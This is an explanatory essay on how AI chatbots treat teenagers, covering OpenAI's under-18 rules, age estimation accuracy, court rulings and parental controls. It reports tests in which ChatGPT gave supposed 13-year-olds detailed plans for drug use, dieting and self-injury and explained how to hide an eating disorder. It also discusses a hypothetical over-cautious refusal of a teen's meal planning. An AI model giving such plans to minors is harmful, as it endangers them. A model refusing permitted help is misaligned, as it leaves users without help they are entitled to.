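Three months later, OpenAI announced its Under-18 Principles and promised to put teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". The rule it wrote for the model is narrower. According to a copy of the text on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, the model should choose the safer option when a teenager's other interests conflict with "serious safety concerns". Almost any plan carries some risk, so under the broader promise a model could refuse to help with a plan because the income is uncertain, whereas the narrower rule would require a much more serious risk.

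Under the other three commitments, the model should steer teenagers towards family, friends and local professionals for support. It should speak to them with warmth and respect, without talking down to them or treating them as adults. It should also explain what it can and can't do, and remind them that it isn't human.

OpenAI gives these principles the highest rank in its chain of command, the order in which its models obey conflicting instructions. The company's fixed rules come first, followed by rules that only OpenAI can adjust, instructions from businesses that build on its models, the user's requests, and finally defaults that context can change without an explicit instruction. Nobody can waive a fixed rule during a conversation, so neither a mature 17-year-old nor her parents can turn off the rules for teenagers.

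### The same request at 15 and at 35

Altman's examples and the December principles show where a teenager should get a different answer from an adult.

| Request | Adult | Teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Flirt with the user | Yes, if asked | No |
| Help with a story that depicts a suicide | Yes | Altman: no. December principles: nothing that romanticises suicide or gives instructions |
| Play out a sword fight in the first person, without gore | Usually | No |
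| Plan a week of intermittent fasting | May help | No |
| Explain a stunt that is legal but risky | May help | Much more restricted |
| Help hide something unsafe from the family | Balances autonomy and safety | No, if the aim is to hide it from trusted caregivers |

Altman wrote that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. But the December principles would allow a class discussion of *Romeo and Juliet*, and would allow a frightened teenager to talk about what she is feeling. Letting her talk seems better for her, as long as the model also helps her find a person to talk to.

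Some of the safety rules also take a position on contested values. OpenAI's October 2025 rules (OpenAI, 2025) have the model answer a straightforward question about sexual intercourse in plain medical terms. The December principles limit explicit detail for teenagers even in educational discussions. A model could still explain contraception to a 15-year-old, but it might give less detail than her biology teacher would. Families disagree about how much she should know, and OpenAI settles part of that disagreement for all of them by treating explicitness as a safety matter.

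Under the principles, the model should also take extra care not to enable "gendered appearance ideals". This is sensible when a boy asks whether his jaw is too weak. But a girl might ask for help following her family's religious rules about how women dress, and the model would have to decide whether those rules count as an appearance ideal.

The 16-year-old vegetarian could run into a similar problem, because the principles forbid restrictive eating advice. OpenAI's example is intermittent fasting, so it probably didn't mean to include vegetarian diets, but it also tells the model to be cautious when in doubt. If the model refused to help her plan her meals, she would have worse information about iron and protein, and the refusal would help her parents win the argument.

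By contrast, the rule about secrets is fairly precise. It covers communications, symptoms and supplies connected with unsafe behaviour. The model should refuse to help if the gamer wants to hide a wrist injury so she can keep training, but the rule doesn't clearly apply if she only wants to read about esports contracts without her father knowing.

### When nobody is in danger

OpenAI's general principles apply to teenagers as well as adults, and the teenage rules add to them. So when the teenage rules don't cover a request, the model should treat it much as it would an adult's. In one of OpenAI's examples for adults, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would break the rules if it first asked the user to justify the business ethically. By the same reasoning, the model has little reason to make the gamer defend esports.

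OpenAI's written rules seem to defer to the teenager on contested values by omission. The company did not explain why a 14-year-old's ambitions should have the same standing as a 40-year-old's, and its principles do not require the model to consider whether she has held an ambition for three weeks or three years.

Parents have no separate rank in the chain of command. Suppose the gamer pastes in a message in which her father tells ChatGPT not to help her drop science. In the text on CSDN, quoted material has no authority by default, so the model should treat the message as information about what he wants. He can change some settings if he and his daughter link their accounts. Under the principles, he is also one of several trusted adults, such as a teacher or counsellor, to whom the model may send her. In a statement published by ConnectSafely, an online-safety organisation, OpenAI promises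 families "meaningful control", but this covers features, hours and alerts, not the advice ChatGPT gives.

A parent who uses ChatGPT has a user's authority in his own conversations. If a father who is a plumber asks it to write a speech in praise of plumbing, it should help him. But OpenAI prohibits using its models for targeted manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. That would presumably cover the father using ChatGPT to steer his son in secret, though the passage seems to be written with governments and large operators in mind.

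OpenAI's rules for agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) come closest to the caution that a 14-year-old needs. Under these rules, an agent that is unsure of a user's goals or values should limit irreversible harm. This would apply if the gamer asked ChatGPT to email the school for her, but it wouldn't clearly apply if she asked for the wording and sent the email herself, even though the consequences would be the same.

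### What OpenAI added in August 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate mode for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI places users in it automatically if they give an age in that range or its system estimates they are under 18.

The new mode includes rules about learning as well as danger. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with built-in safety tools and parental controls* reports that ChatGPT can detect when a student is trying to shortcut an assignment and redirect her to Study Mode, which works through problems with questions and hints. OpenAI has decided that a teenager's interest in learning should sometimes count for more than her wish to finish quickly. Most parents and teachers would agree, but this is paternalism about education, and the commitment to put safety first doesn't justify it, because copying a homework answer puts nobody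 in danger.

OpenAI also extended its limits on how ChatGPT relates to teenagers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, the chatbot should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, call itself a friend, or imply that it has feelings. These rules partly address circular deference, but ChatGPT could still praise every tournament result in a neutral voice.

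Teenagers can still set everyday preferences such as accent colour and voice, and either they or their parents can choose the hours when Study Mode is the default. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, point out that users can also make the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic. They think this may conflict with the ban on implying feelings, because a warm voice can affect a teenager whatever the chatbot claims about itself. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports this concern, since children felt much closer to the warm chatbot than to the plain one.

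### Companies that exclude minors or ask their parents

Anthropic requires users of its consumer service to be at least 18, or older where local law sets a higher age, according to the rule quoted in October 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Parents can't consent on a child's behalf, so the company's judgement prevails over both the teenager's and the parents'. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* let a school give its employees access to Anthropic's services. A teacher could therefore plan a lesson with Claude, but the terms don't give pupils accounts.

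Minors can still reach Claude through other companies' products. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Products Serving Minors*, Anthropic requires any app that children might use to block adult content, protect them from harm and follow child-safety laws, and can cut off a company that doesn't. These rules, too, are about harm, and they leave the app's maker to decide whether a careers app for 15-year-olds should favour the pupil's ambitions, her parents' or the school's.

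Some minors will also lie about their age to use Claude directly. Under Anthropic's constitution for the model, Claude should adjust its replies if there are signs that a user is a minor, but should not assume so on weak evidence. Until such a sign appears, a 14-year-old who lies about their age will get the same answers as an adult on topics from diets to careers.

Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce the limit. Australia's eSafety Commissioner says that teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

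TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that the company also introduced Stories, in which users choose how the characters and plot develop. A teenager can direct a story about a knight, but she can no longer ask him for advice, such as whether to leave school. Character.AI has made the safety decision for her and her parents, and left her to make choices about the plot. Contested values seldom come up because she can't have a conversation with the characters.

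Google has given parents a larger role. In 2025 it began offering its Gemini assistant to children under 13 through Family Link, which parents use to manage a child's Google account. Parents decide whether the child can use Gemini, Google decides what to filter, and the child chooses what to ask within those limits. Letting parents turn an assistant off doesn't settle what it should tell a child who wants a different life from the one her parents have planned.

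In October 2025, Meta said it would let parents block their teenagers from private chats with its AI characters, the invented personalities available on its apps. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until it had built a new version, taking over a safety decision it had planned to leave to families. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant, where questions about careers and religion are more likely to come up, and the suspension didn't address whose values that assistant should follow.

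### What tests have found

AI models may not follow the rules written for them. OpenAI says its Model Spec usually describes how models should behave up to three months in the future, and that training can miss unusual cases or teach the wrong lesson. In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the rules as possible. It reports that newer models follow the rules better, although part of the difference is due to judging older models by newer rules. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test, so outside checks are still necessary.

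In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as vulnerable 13-year-olds and talk to ChatGPT. The group also repeated its questions on a larger scale and classed more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous. Republic World's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Teens, Promising a More Age-Appropriate Chatbot* reports that ChatGPT usually warned the supposed teenagers about the risks, then gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use, low-calorie diets or self-injury. It also explained how to conceal an eating disorder. A model that followed the December principles would refuse these requests, but the test was done before they were published, so it can't show whether they work.

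Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025. Torney and Radesky report that the testers found weaknesses and rated the risk as high overall and unacceptable for mental health support. These ratings are expert judgements and don't measure how often the safeguards fail.

When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026, Torney and Radesky had not been able to test it. They wanted to know how easily a student could get around the homework reminder, for example by logging out, and how often the alerts to parents fail. They also noticed that a visualisation in OpenAI's launch material showed the ideal gas law incorrectly. OpenAI has promised to include results for under-18s in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models.

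All of this testing concerns safety or learning, and there seems to be no published test of whose values a chatbot follows when a teenager disagrees with her parents. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Testers could send the gamer's request from accounts aged 14, 17 and 30, and vary whether the parents object. They could then swap the careers, so that the parents want gaming and the girl wants pharmacy. If the chatbot asked the 14-year-old gamer whether the ambition was really her own but never asked the 14-year-old who wants to be a pharmacist, it would be favoring pharmacy over gaming. If it helped with both careers until the parents objected, it would be deferring to the parents, regardless of the company's rules.

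### Does exclusion protect children or the company?

Excluding minors lowers a company's risk of being sued. Character.AI had a strong reason to reduce that risk, because several families had sued it before it announced its ban. But the excluded children may move to a less careful service that has no rules for them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the decision, while others questioned how the company would check ages and whether the ban would deal with the wider harms of chatbots.

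Nobody seems to have measured where Character.AI's teenage users went, so the claim that bans push children to worse services remains a guess. It is a reasonable one for a determined 16-year-old, who can find another companion app in minutes. She may also be able to stay on Character.AI by faking her date of birth, which Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns is easy because users enter it themselves. She would then get the adult service with none of the protections meant for her.

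But the same motive can produce a good rule. If a product's main attraction is a character that seems to care about the user, the company can't remove the risk of attachment without removing most of the product. TechCrunch's *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* found mixed reactions on the service's Reddit forum, where some affected teenagers said they were disappointed but still thought the ban was right. People who post on a forum aren't a representative sample, but their comments count against the idea that the ban served only the company.

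The objection is stronger against excluding minors from a general assistant. A 14-year-old uses one mostly for information and schoolwork, and excluding her takes away that help along with the risks. How much she loses depends on what else she can use. As long as ChatGPT has a mode for teenagers, she loses fairly little by being unable to use Claude, and she may be better off with a company that has at least written rules for users her age. If every careful developer excluded her, she would have to either lie about her age or use an assistant from a less careful one.

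A company that excludes minors also avoids having to decide whose values to follow when a child disagrees with her parents. Anthropic can leave that question open for its own consumer service as long as its users really are adults. But developers who build apps for minors on Claude have to answer it, and they may have less time and expertise than Anthropic has.

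## How can a service tell that a user is a child?

OpenAI's rules for teenagers apply to the gamer only if ChatGPT treats her account as a teenager's. If she entered her mother's date of birth when she signed up, it may treat her as an adult until something suggests she is younger. Anthropic's ban on users under 18 has the same weakness. Age assurance covers any method of establishing a user's age or age band. A service can ask her age, check a document, get her age from her phone, estimate it from her face, or infer it from how she uses her account.

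### Asking her, her passport or her phone

Asking for a date of birth is easy and identifies the age of anyone who answers truthfully. But teenagers who want the adult version have a reason to lie, and few adults pretend to be children, so nearly all the errors classify minors as adults.

A document check is much harder to fool. The service, or a company it hires, reads the date of birth on a passport or driving licence and compares the photograph with a live selfie, so the girl can't upload her mother's licence. But many 14-year-olds have no passport and are too young for a driving licence, so documents are better at proving that someone is an adult than that someone is a child. A service that relies on them has to guess whether anyone who hasn't shown one is a child, and that includes adults who have no document or don't want to hand it over.

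From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1043 will require operating-system providers and app stores to have users indicate their age, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Apps will then receive a signal with one of four age bands: 12 and under, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law treats a developer that receives the signal as having "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, so the developer can't later claim it thought a child was an adult. The state can seek fines of up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

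The signal doesn't require a document, and it still depends on somebody telling the truth. But a user gives her age once, perhaps while a parent is setting up her first phone, rather than privately to every app. The method fails if she inherits her father's old tablet and it is still signed in as him, because ChatGPT would receive a signal that she is over 18. The age bands are narrower than OpenAI's single group of 13- to 17-year-olds, so a developer could use them to give older teenagers more say.

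### Estimating age from a face

Developers train facial age estimation software on photographs of people whose ages they know. The software can then estimate a person's age in years from a new photograph. It doesn't need to identify the person, and the service can delete the photograph afterwards.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most detailed measurements of how accurately software estimates age from photographs of faces. Developers can submit software at any time, and NIST runs it on millions of photographs from visas, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lowest average error on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years.

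An age estimate that is off by three years can classify a 16-year-old as an adult. Services can allow for such errors by setting the threshold well above 18. Under a rule known as Challenge 25, anyone who looks 25 or older gets in, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. The table shows how often software from three developers estimated that people of each true age were at least 25. The figures come from the August 2025 edition of the NIST report. They are based on immigration-office photographs and averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth.

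| Software | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (second version) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Yoti (third version) | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

Idemia's software let through very few 17-year-olds, but it would also have required more proof from 97% of 18-year-olds. This is hard to avoid because a face changes little between 17 and 18. The software would have sent 14% of adults for a second check, on an average that counts each age from 18 to 71 equally. Raising the age threshold to 28 would reduce the share of 17-year-olds let through to 0.7% but increase the share of adults sent for a second check to 19%. A chatbot with mostly young adult users would send a larger share of them for a second check than these averages suggest.

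The averages also hide differences between groups. With most of the software, girls were more likely than boys to pass as 25. One of Innovatrics' programs did fairly well overall but judged 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older, compared with 1.4% of those born in East Asia and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. If a chatbot used this program, girls born in East Africa would be the most likely to miss out on the chatbot's protections for teenagers.

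Newer software seems to be improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and gaps between groups had shrunk by NIST's update of 15 May 2026. Dermalog then had the lowest false positive rate under Challenge 25, at 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. We can't compare this figure directly with the table because it isn't broken down by age. A low average error can also mislead a company choosing software. In the February update, one program from ROC had the smallest average error for South Asian women, but Biometric Update reports that it ranked only 25th for false positives among people aged 17 to 22.

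All of these tests used stored photographs. Most teenagers would take a selfie in a bedroom, perhaps in poor light, and NIST found that the software often did worse on webcam pictures taken at the border than on office portraits. NIST did not test make-up, disguises or other attempts to deceive the software.

Australia ran a trial closer to everyday use, assessing more than 60 technologies from 48 companies, according to the Australian Government. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* concluded that age estimation works well enough for Australian services to use and that the companies' accuracy claims were generally sound. It also found that some systems were less accurate for older adults, people who weren't white, and women and girls close to the age limit. Biometric Update quotes its warning of a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of a limit. For a limit of 18, this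 covers nearly everyone from 15 to 21. The Particle.news digest *Australia's Age-Check Report Backs Under-16 Social Media Ban* says that the tests wrongly rejected about 8.5% of 16-year-olds.

The trial's findings on fairness are disputed. Its final report found no significant evidence of unequal error rates across skin tones. The Guardian then analysed the data and found lower accuracy for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Both findings could be true, since skin tone and ethnic background are different measures. The Free Speech Union of Australia, which campaigns against age checks, says the trial's own team appointed the only peer reviewer.

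### Inferring age from an account

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is usually active, changes in usage over time, and the age the user gave. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. A user who asks about photosynthesis at four on weekday afternoons is probably a pupil, but could be a biology teacher. The gamer's questions would probably reveal that she is a child, since few adults ask how to drop science at school. If she had asked only about tournament tactics, late at night, the system might have taken her for a 20-year-old student.

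When the system can't estimate someone's age with confidence, or has too little information, OpenAI applies the safeguards for teenagers. The system's estimate can also change, so OpenAI may move someone who has used the adult version for months to ChatGPT for Teens and email her an invitation to verify her age.

Adults whom OpenAI has mistaken for minors can correct this through Persona, a company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once Persona has confirmed that someone is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age. In January, OpenAI promised that adults would "always" have a fast way to do this. According to its help page, however, adults whom the system has moved out of the adult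 version can verify at any time, while other accounts may not have the option.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the system's error rates. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder puts the number of users under 18 at about 100 million a week, so 12% would be about 12 million. The system may have improved since. There is no matching figure for adults classed as minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in teen mode and resented having to give up their privacy to get out.

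A service is likely to learn about only one of the two kinds of error from complaints, because adults wrongly placed in teen mode notice and object, while a 15-year-old wrongly given the adult version has little reason to report it. Her parents can't correct the mistake themselves, because OpenAI lets only the account holder verify their age. OpenAI also has a financial reason not to flag too many people as under 18, since it shows no advertisements to accounts it treats that way.

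### A million invented users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It therefore misses 10,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults. Adults are much less likely than minors to be flagged, but there are nine times as many of them, so they make up a third of the users in teen mode.

The company could make the classifier stricter, so that it catches 98% of minors but wrongly flags 15% of adults.

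| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors in teen mode | 90,000 | 98,000 |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Adults in teen mode | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Minors as a share of teen mode | 67% | 42% |

The stricter setting protects 8,000 more minors and restricts 90,000 more adults, or about 11 adults for each extra minor, so most people in teen mode are now adults. The result also depends on the share of users who are minors. If only 2% of the million users were minors, even the looser setting would put 49,000 adults in teen mode and only 18,000 minors.

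Whether 11 adults is too many depends on what they lose. In ChatGPT, a wrongly flagged accountant can still get help with his tax return or his plan to enter a monastery, though a novelist may not get help with a scene about self-harm. On a service that excludes minors altogether, the same error locks an adult out. The stricter setting is therefore easier to justify for a mild teen mode than for a ban. It also matters what the extra minors caught by the stricter setting gain, which could be a lot on a chatbot that plays romantic characters. The gamer would gain little on the question of her career, because OpenAI's rules for teenagers barely cover it.

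A miss rate of 12% would put OpenAI's system near the looser setting. Without the error rate for adults, nobody outside the company can tell how many adults the system wrongly restricts to achieve that, or whether a better classifier could reduce both errors at once.

### Privacy, access and evasion

Any check that works better than asking users their age has to collect information about them, and most of them are adults. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI called identity checks a "privacy compromise for adults", but a worthwhile one.

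Supporters of age checks reply that a service needs to learn very little. Verifymy, a company in Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, can tell a website that a user is over 18 without passing on anything else. The trial concluded that checks can be private and effective. But in preliminary findings quoted by Biometric Update, it warned that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified her age. Providers would have to keep records they could otherwise delete, and users cannot check which providers do this.

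Inferring age from behaviour spares users from uploading a document, but it means analysing their conversations for a purpose they didn't have in mind. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* notes that such a system keeps accumulating data about how people use the chatbot. OpenAI has the conversations anyway, but a girl who asks about a missed period may not realise that the system can also use her question to estimate her age.

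Some people will ask certain questions only if they can stay anonymous. A man who wants to talk about his gambling debts may give up when a website asks for his passport, even if the website would never link it to his questions. Having a separate company check his age and tell the website only yes or no will reassure him only if he believes the system works as described. OpenAI reduces this problem by letting people who refuse to verify their age stay in teen mode, unless it has notified them that verification is required.

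Age checks can also exclude people who have no passport or driving licence, or who have left few traces online. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E*, on inferring age from existing records, examined how well the technology served people with little documentation or digital history. The usual remedy is to offer several methods, so that someone who fails one can try another. This helps most people, but the same person can fail more than one method. For example, software might misjudge an 18-year-old refugee's age from her face, and the service might then ask for a document she doesn't have.

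Teenagers can get around most checks with some effort. They can have an older brother do the face scan, use his account, or move to a service that doesn't check ages. Most systems in the Australian trial had defences against tricks such as holding a photograph up to the camera, and their makers were preparing for faked video. An imperfect check can still be useful, because it may keep out a curious 12-year-old even if a determined 16-year-old gets past it. Developers can also protect teenagers who get past the check by keeping the most important safeguards, such as those for suicidal users, in the adult version.

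### What the Supreme Court allowed in Texas

In the United States, a law that requires age checks must also satisfy the First Amendment, because it makes adults identify themselves before they can read or watch lawful material. In 2004, the Supreme Court held that a federal law meant to keep minors off sexually explicit websites was probably unconstitutional for this reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025).

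By contrast, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) upheld a Texas law requiring commercial websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors, according to Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*. Tech Policy Press reports that a federal judge had sided with the trade association that sued, partly because there were less restrictive ways to protect children, but an appeals court had restored the age checks.

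The Supreme Court upheld age verification for online adult content in June 2025. The justices disagreed mainly about how strictly courts should review a law that requires it. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test, because he thought the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan wanted strict scrutiny, and two other justices joined her dissent, according to the ABA Journal. *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, from the free-speech group FIRE, criticises the majority for reasoning that adults have no right to such material "without verifying one's age".

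*Paxton* concerned material that states may keep from minors, so Texas could check ages to enforce a valid rule. Most of what a general assistant writes is something a 14-year-old has every right to read, such as answers about careers, chemistry or other religions. A state that required everyone to prove their age before asking such questions could not simply rely on *Paxton*. New York's new requirement to check ages before offering certain chatbot features falls somewhere in between, and courts may have to decide which test applies. The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so OpenAI can run its own age checks without relying on the decision.

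### What a correct age leaves out

Even a perfect age check would establish only when the gamer was born. That is enough to apply a law or company rule that names an age, but not to decide how far to defer to her, because her date of birth doesn't show how settled her ambition is or how well she understands the odds. The psychologists' tests are too unreliable for a service to sort individuals by maturity instead.

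OpenAI built its system to predict a user's age from behaviour, such as what the user talks about, and not to measure maturity. If a thoughtful 16-year-old gets the adult version because she asks about taxes and elections, her maturity is not the reason, since an impulsive 16-year-old with the same interests would get it too. A 30-year-old who is up all night asking about cartoons may be put in teen mode, although his values have been settled for years.

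A user also goes from child to adult overnight, though maturity and values don't change that quickly. When the gamer turns 18, OpenAI will move her account to the adult version if it has her verified date of birth, even though she will understand the risks of her plan no better than she did the day before.

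## What do parental controls give to parents and take from children?

Until the gamer turns 18, her parents can ask for some control over how she uses ChatGPT. Parental controls are settings that can let a parent block a service, limit its features or hours, see what the child says to it, and get alerts from the company when the child seems to be in danger. A parent can have one of these powers without the others. If the gamer's father shuts off ChatGPT at ten every night, he still doesn't know what she asked it at nine. Being able to read all her conversations would let him influence what she asks next, even if he restricted nothing.

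### What companies let parents do

OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its launch post. Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and the other has to accept. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent can then turn off features such as memory, voice, image generation and connections to health data. The parent can also make new chats open in Study Mode, or set quiet hours when ChatGPT doesn't work. Nearly all the features are on by default, and there are no quiet hours unless the parent sets them.

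The teenager can see these settings but can't change them, though she can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then tells her parent, who can no longer control the settings or receive alerts. This seems fair to a 17-year-old, who can unlink if she is willing to discuss it at home. It protects a 13-year-old less well, because a child who is discussing something dangerous has the most reason to unlink, and her parents learn only that she did.

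Parents can't read their teenager's conversations or get transcripts from OpenAI's support staff, but they can get alerts. OpenAI notifies the linked parent if trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm, or behaviour that may point to an eating disorder. It also notifies the parent when it closes a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI added that alert in July 2026 and says it is not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. Each alert briefly describes the concern without quoting the teenager. OpenAI expects some false alarms and considers them better than not alerting parents. A false alarm could hurt the 16-year-old vegetarian, because her parents would have a message from OpenAI suggesting that her diet was a disorder.

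Meta lets parents see more. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a supervising parent can see up to ten topics a teenager has raised with Meta AI in the past week, but not the messages or replies. The teenager can see the same topics. Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking* reports that a sensitive topic such as self-harm appears on the parent's dashboard even if Meta AI refused to discuss it. In April 2026, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* announced that Meta was also developing alerts about suicide and self-harm. Parents could already set time limits and schedule breaks.

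A list of topics can mislead a parent. If the gamer used Meta AI, her father might learn that she had asked about family arguments, but not that she wanted to break her news to him kindly.

Google lets parents block younger children's access to Gemini much more firmly. A child under 13 with a supervised account can't use Gemini until a parent enables it. Google emails the parent when the child first uses it, and the parent can switch it off at any time. If a parent added supervision to an existing account, Google asks anyone stopping it on an Android phone to sign in as a parent or enter a parent's access code. Google's instructions for stopping supervision on the web don't mention this step, but the website may still require it.

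### Adam's Law

California will soon set some of these controls by law. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to National Law Review, most of its requirements apply only from 1 July 2027. The law covers companion chatbots, which California defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer-service chatbots and some others. ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot, though OpenAI could argue that it doesn't.

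The enacted text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companion chatbots that admit users under 18 to have memory of earlier conversations and push notifications turned off by default for them. The chatbots must also limit a child to one hour in a single session and two hours a day across all the company's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay in place, however mature the child is.

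This reverses OpenAI's arrangement, in which memory is on wherever it is available and nothing limits a teenager's hours until a parent acts. It also changes what a teenager gains by unlinking, because in California she would fall back on the state's limits. To get a third hour, she would need a parent to link an account and allow it, and a 17-year-old whose parents refuse has no other way. Emancipated minors, who are legally independent of their parents, seem to be worse off, because the law doesn't count their parents as parents for this purpose and doesn't let anyone else change the settings.

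The rules on memory loosen at 16. A chatbot may then keep old conversations for the teenager to reopen, as long as the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile of her. Apparently, the company may also turn on full memory by default if it has effective safeguards, such as stopping the chatbot from recalling or extending conversations on risky topics. For the gamer at 14, the chatbot couldn't bring up her old complaints about her father or remind her that she once enjoyed chemistry unless her parents had turned memory on.

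Companies must let parents disable access for a child under 16, but they don't have to offer this for older teenagers. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because parents of a 17-year-old can still adjust the time limits and the law sets no minimum. A father could perhaps allow his son five minutes a day.

The crisis rule is weaker than its sponsors made it sound. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists a requirement to notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Under the enacted text, a company that identifies such a threat must notify a linked parent, give the child a quick way to reach a crisis helpline, or both. A company that offers the helpline therefore doesn't have to notify a parent at this stage. If it does notify a parent, it must tell the child, and it can't use this option if doing so risks serious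 harm to the child. Once the company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself, in circumstances connected with her conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

Legislators had considered giving parents much more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses the 25 June version of the bill, which would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of a harm the bill covered, including financial harm. It would also have given parents a control for "setting preferences for the chatbot's interaction with the child". The enacted law contains neither requirement.

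The law also restricts how a chatbot treats a child. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop it from expressing romantic interest, praising her excessively, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging her from taking a safety concern to an appropriate adult. It mustn't encourage her to get around parental controls or hide her use of it, though it may give her information about abuse and neglect. Companies can't sell a child's data or use personal information from her conversations to target ads at her. They must assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot, and larger companies also need an independent audit. For existing chatbots, the first audit is due by 2029.

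Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations can sue, and parents can sue on their behalf. The law preserves parents' existing rights to request a child's data under California's privacy law, but it doesn't give them a new way to read conversations.

| Power | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Adam's Law, from July 2027 |
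|---|---|---|---|
| Block the service | During quiet hours | During scheduled breaks | Parents can disable access below 16 |
| Limit features or hours | Memory, voice, images, hours and more | Time limits | Memory, notifications and time, restricted by default |
| See what the child says | No | Up to ten topics from the past week | No new power |
| Receive alerts | Self-harm, disordered eating, violence | Self-harm alerts in development in April 2026 | Parent or helpline in a crisis |

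### Do parental controls work?

OpenAI's launch post and help page give no figure for how many families have linked accounts. Many can't have, because a parent who doesn't know that their teenager uses a chatbot has no reason to send an invitation, and some parents in the Pew survey apparently didn't know. CHILD USA, an American child-protection organisation, criticised OpenAI's controls in 2025 for being optional, easy to get around and dependent on imperfect detection. It argued that regulators should judge companies by results, such as how quickly they detect a danger and alert someone.

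Adam's Law deals with the first of these complaints by imposing limits on children whose parents do nothing. It also requires companies to promote their controls and to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use them. But parents still get an alert only if the accounts are linked and the company notices the danger.

The best recent overview of the research is Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, which reviewed 100 studies of AI and people under 18. For most of the risks, researchers had only proposed remedies. They had built few of them and tested fewer, and the tests often measured technical performance instead of whether children were safer. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which even the best moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and AI.

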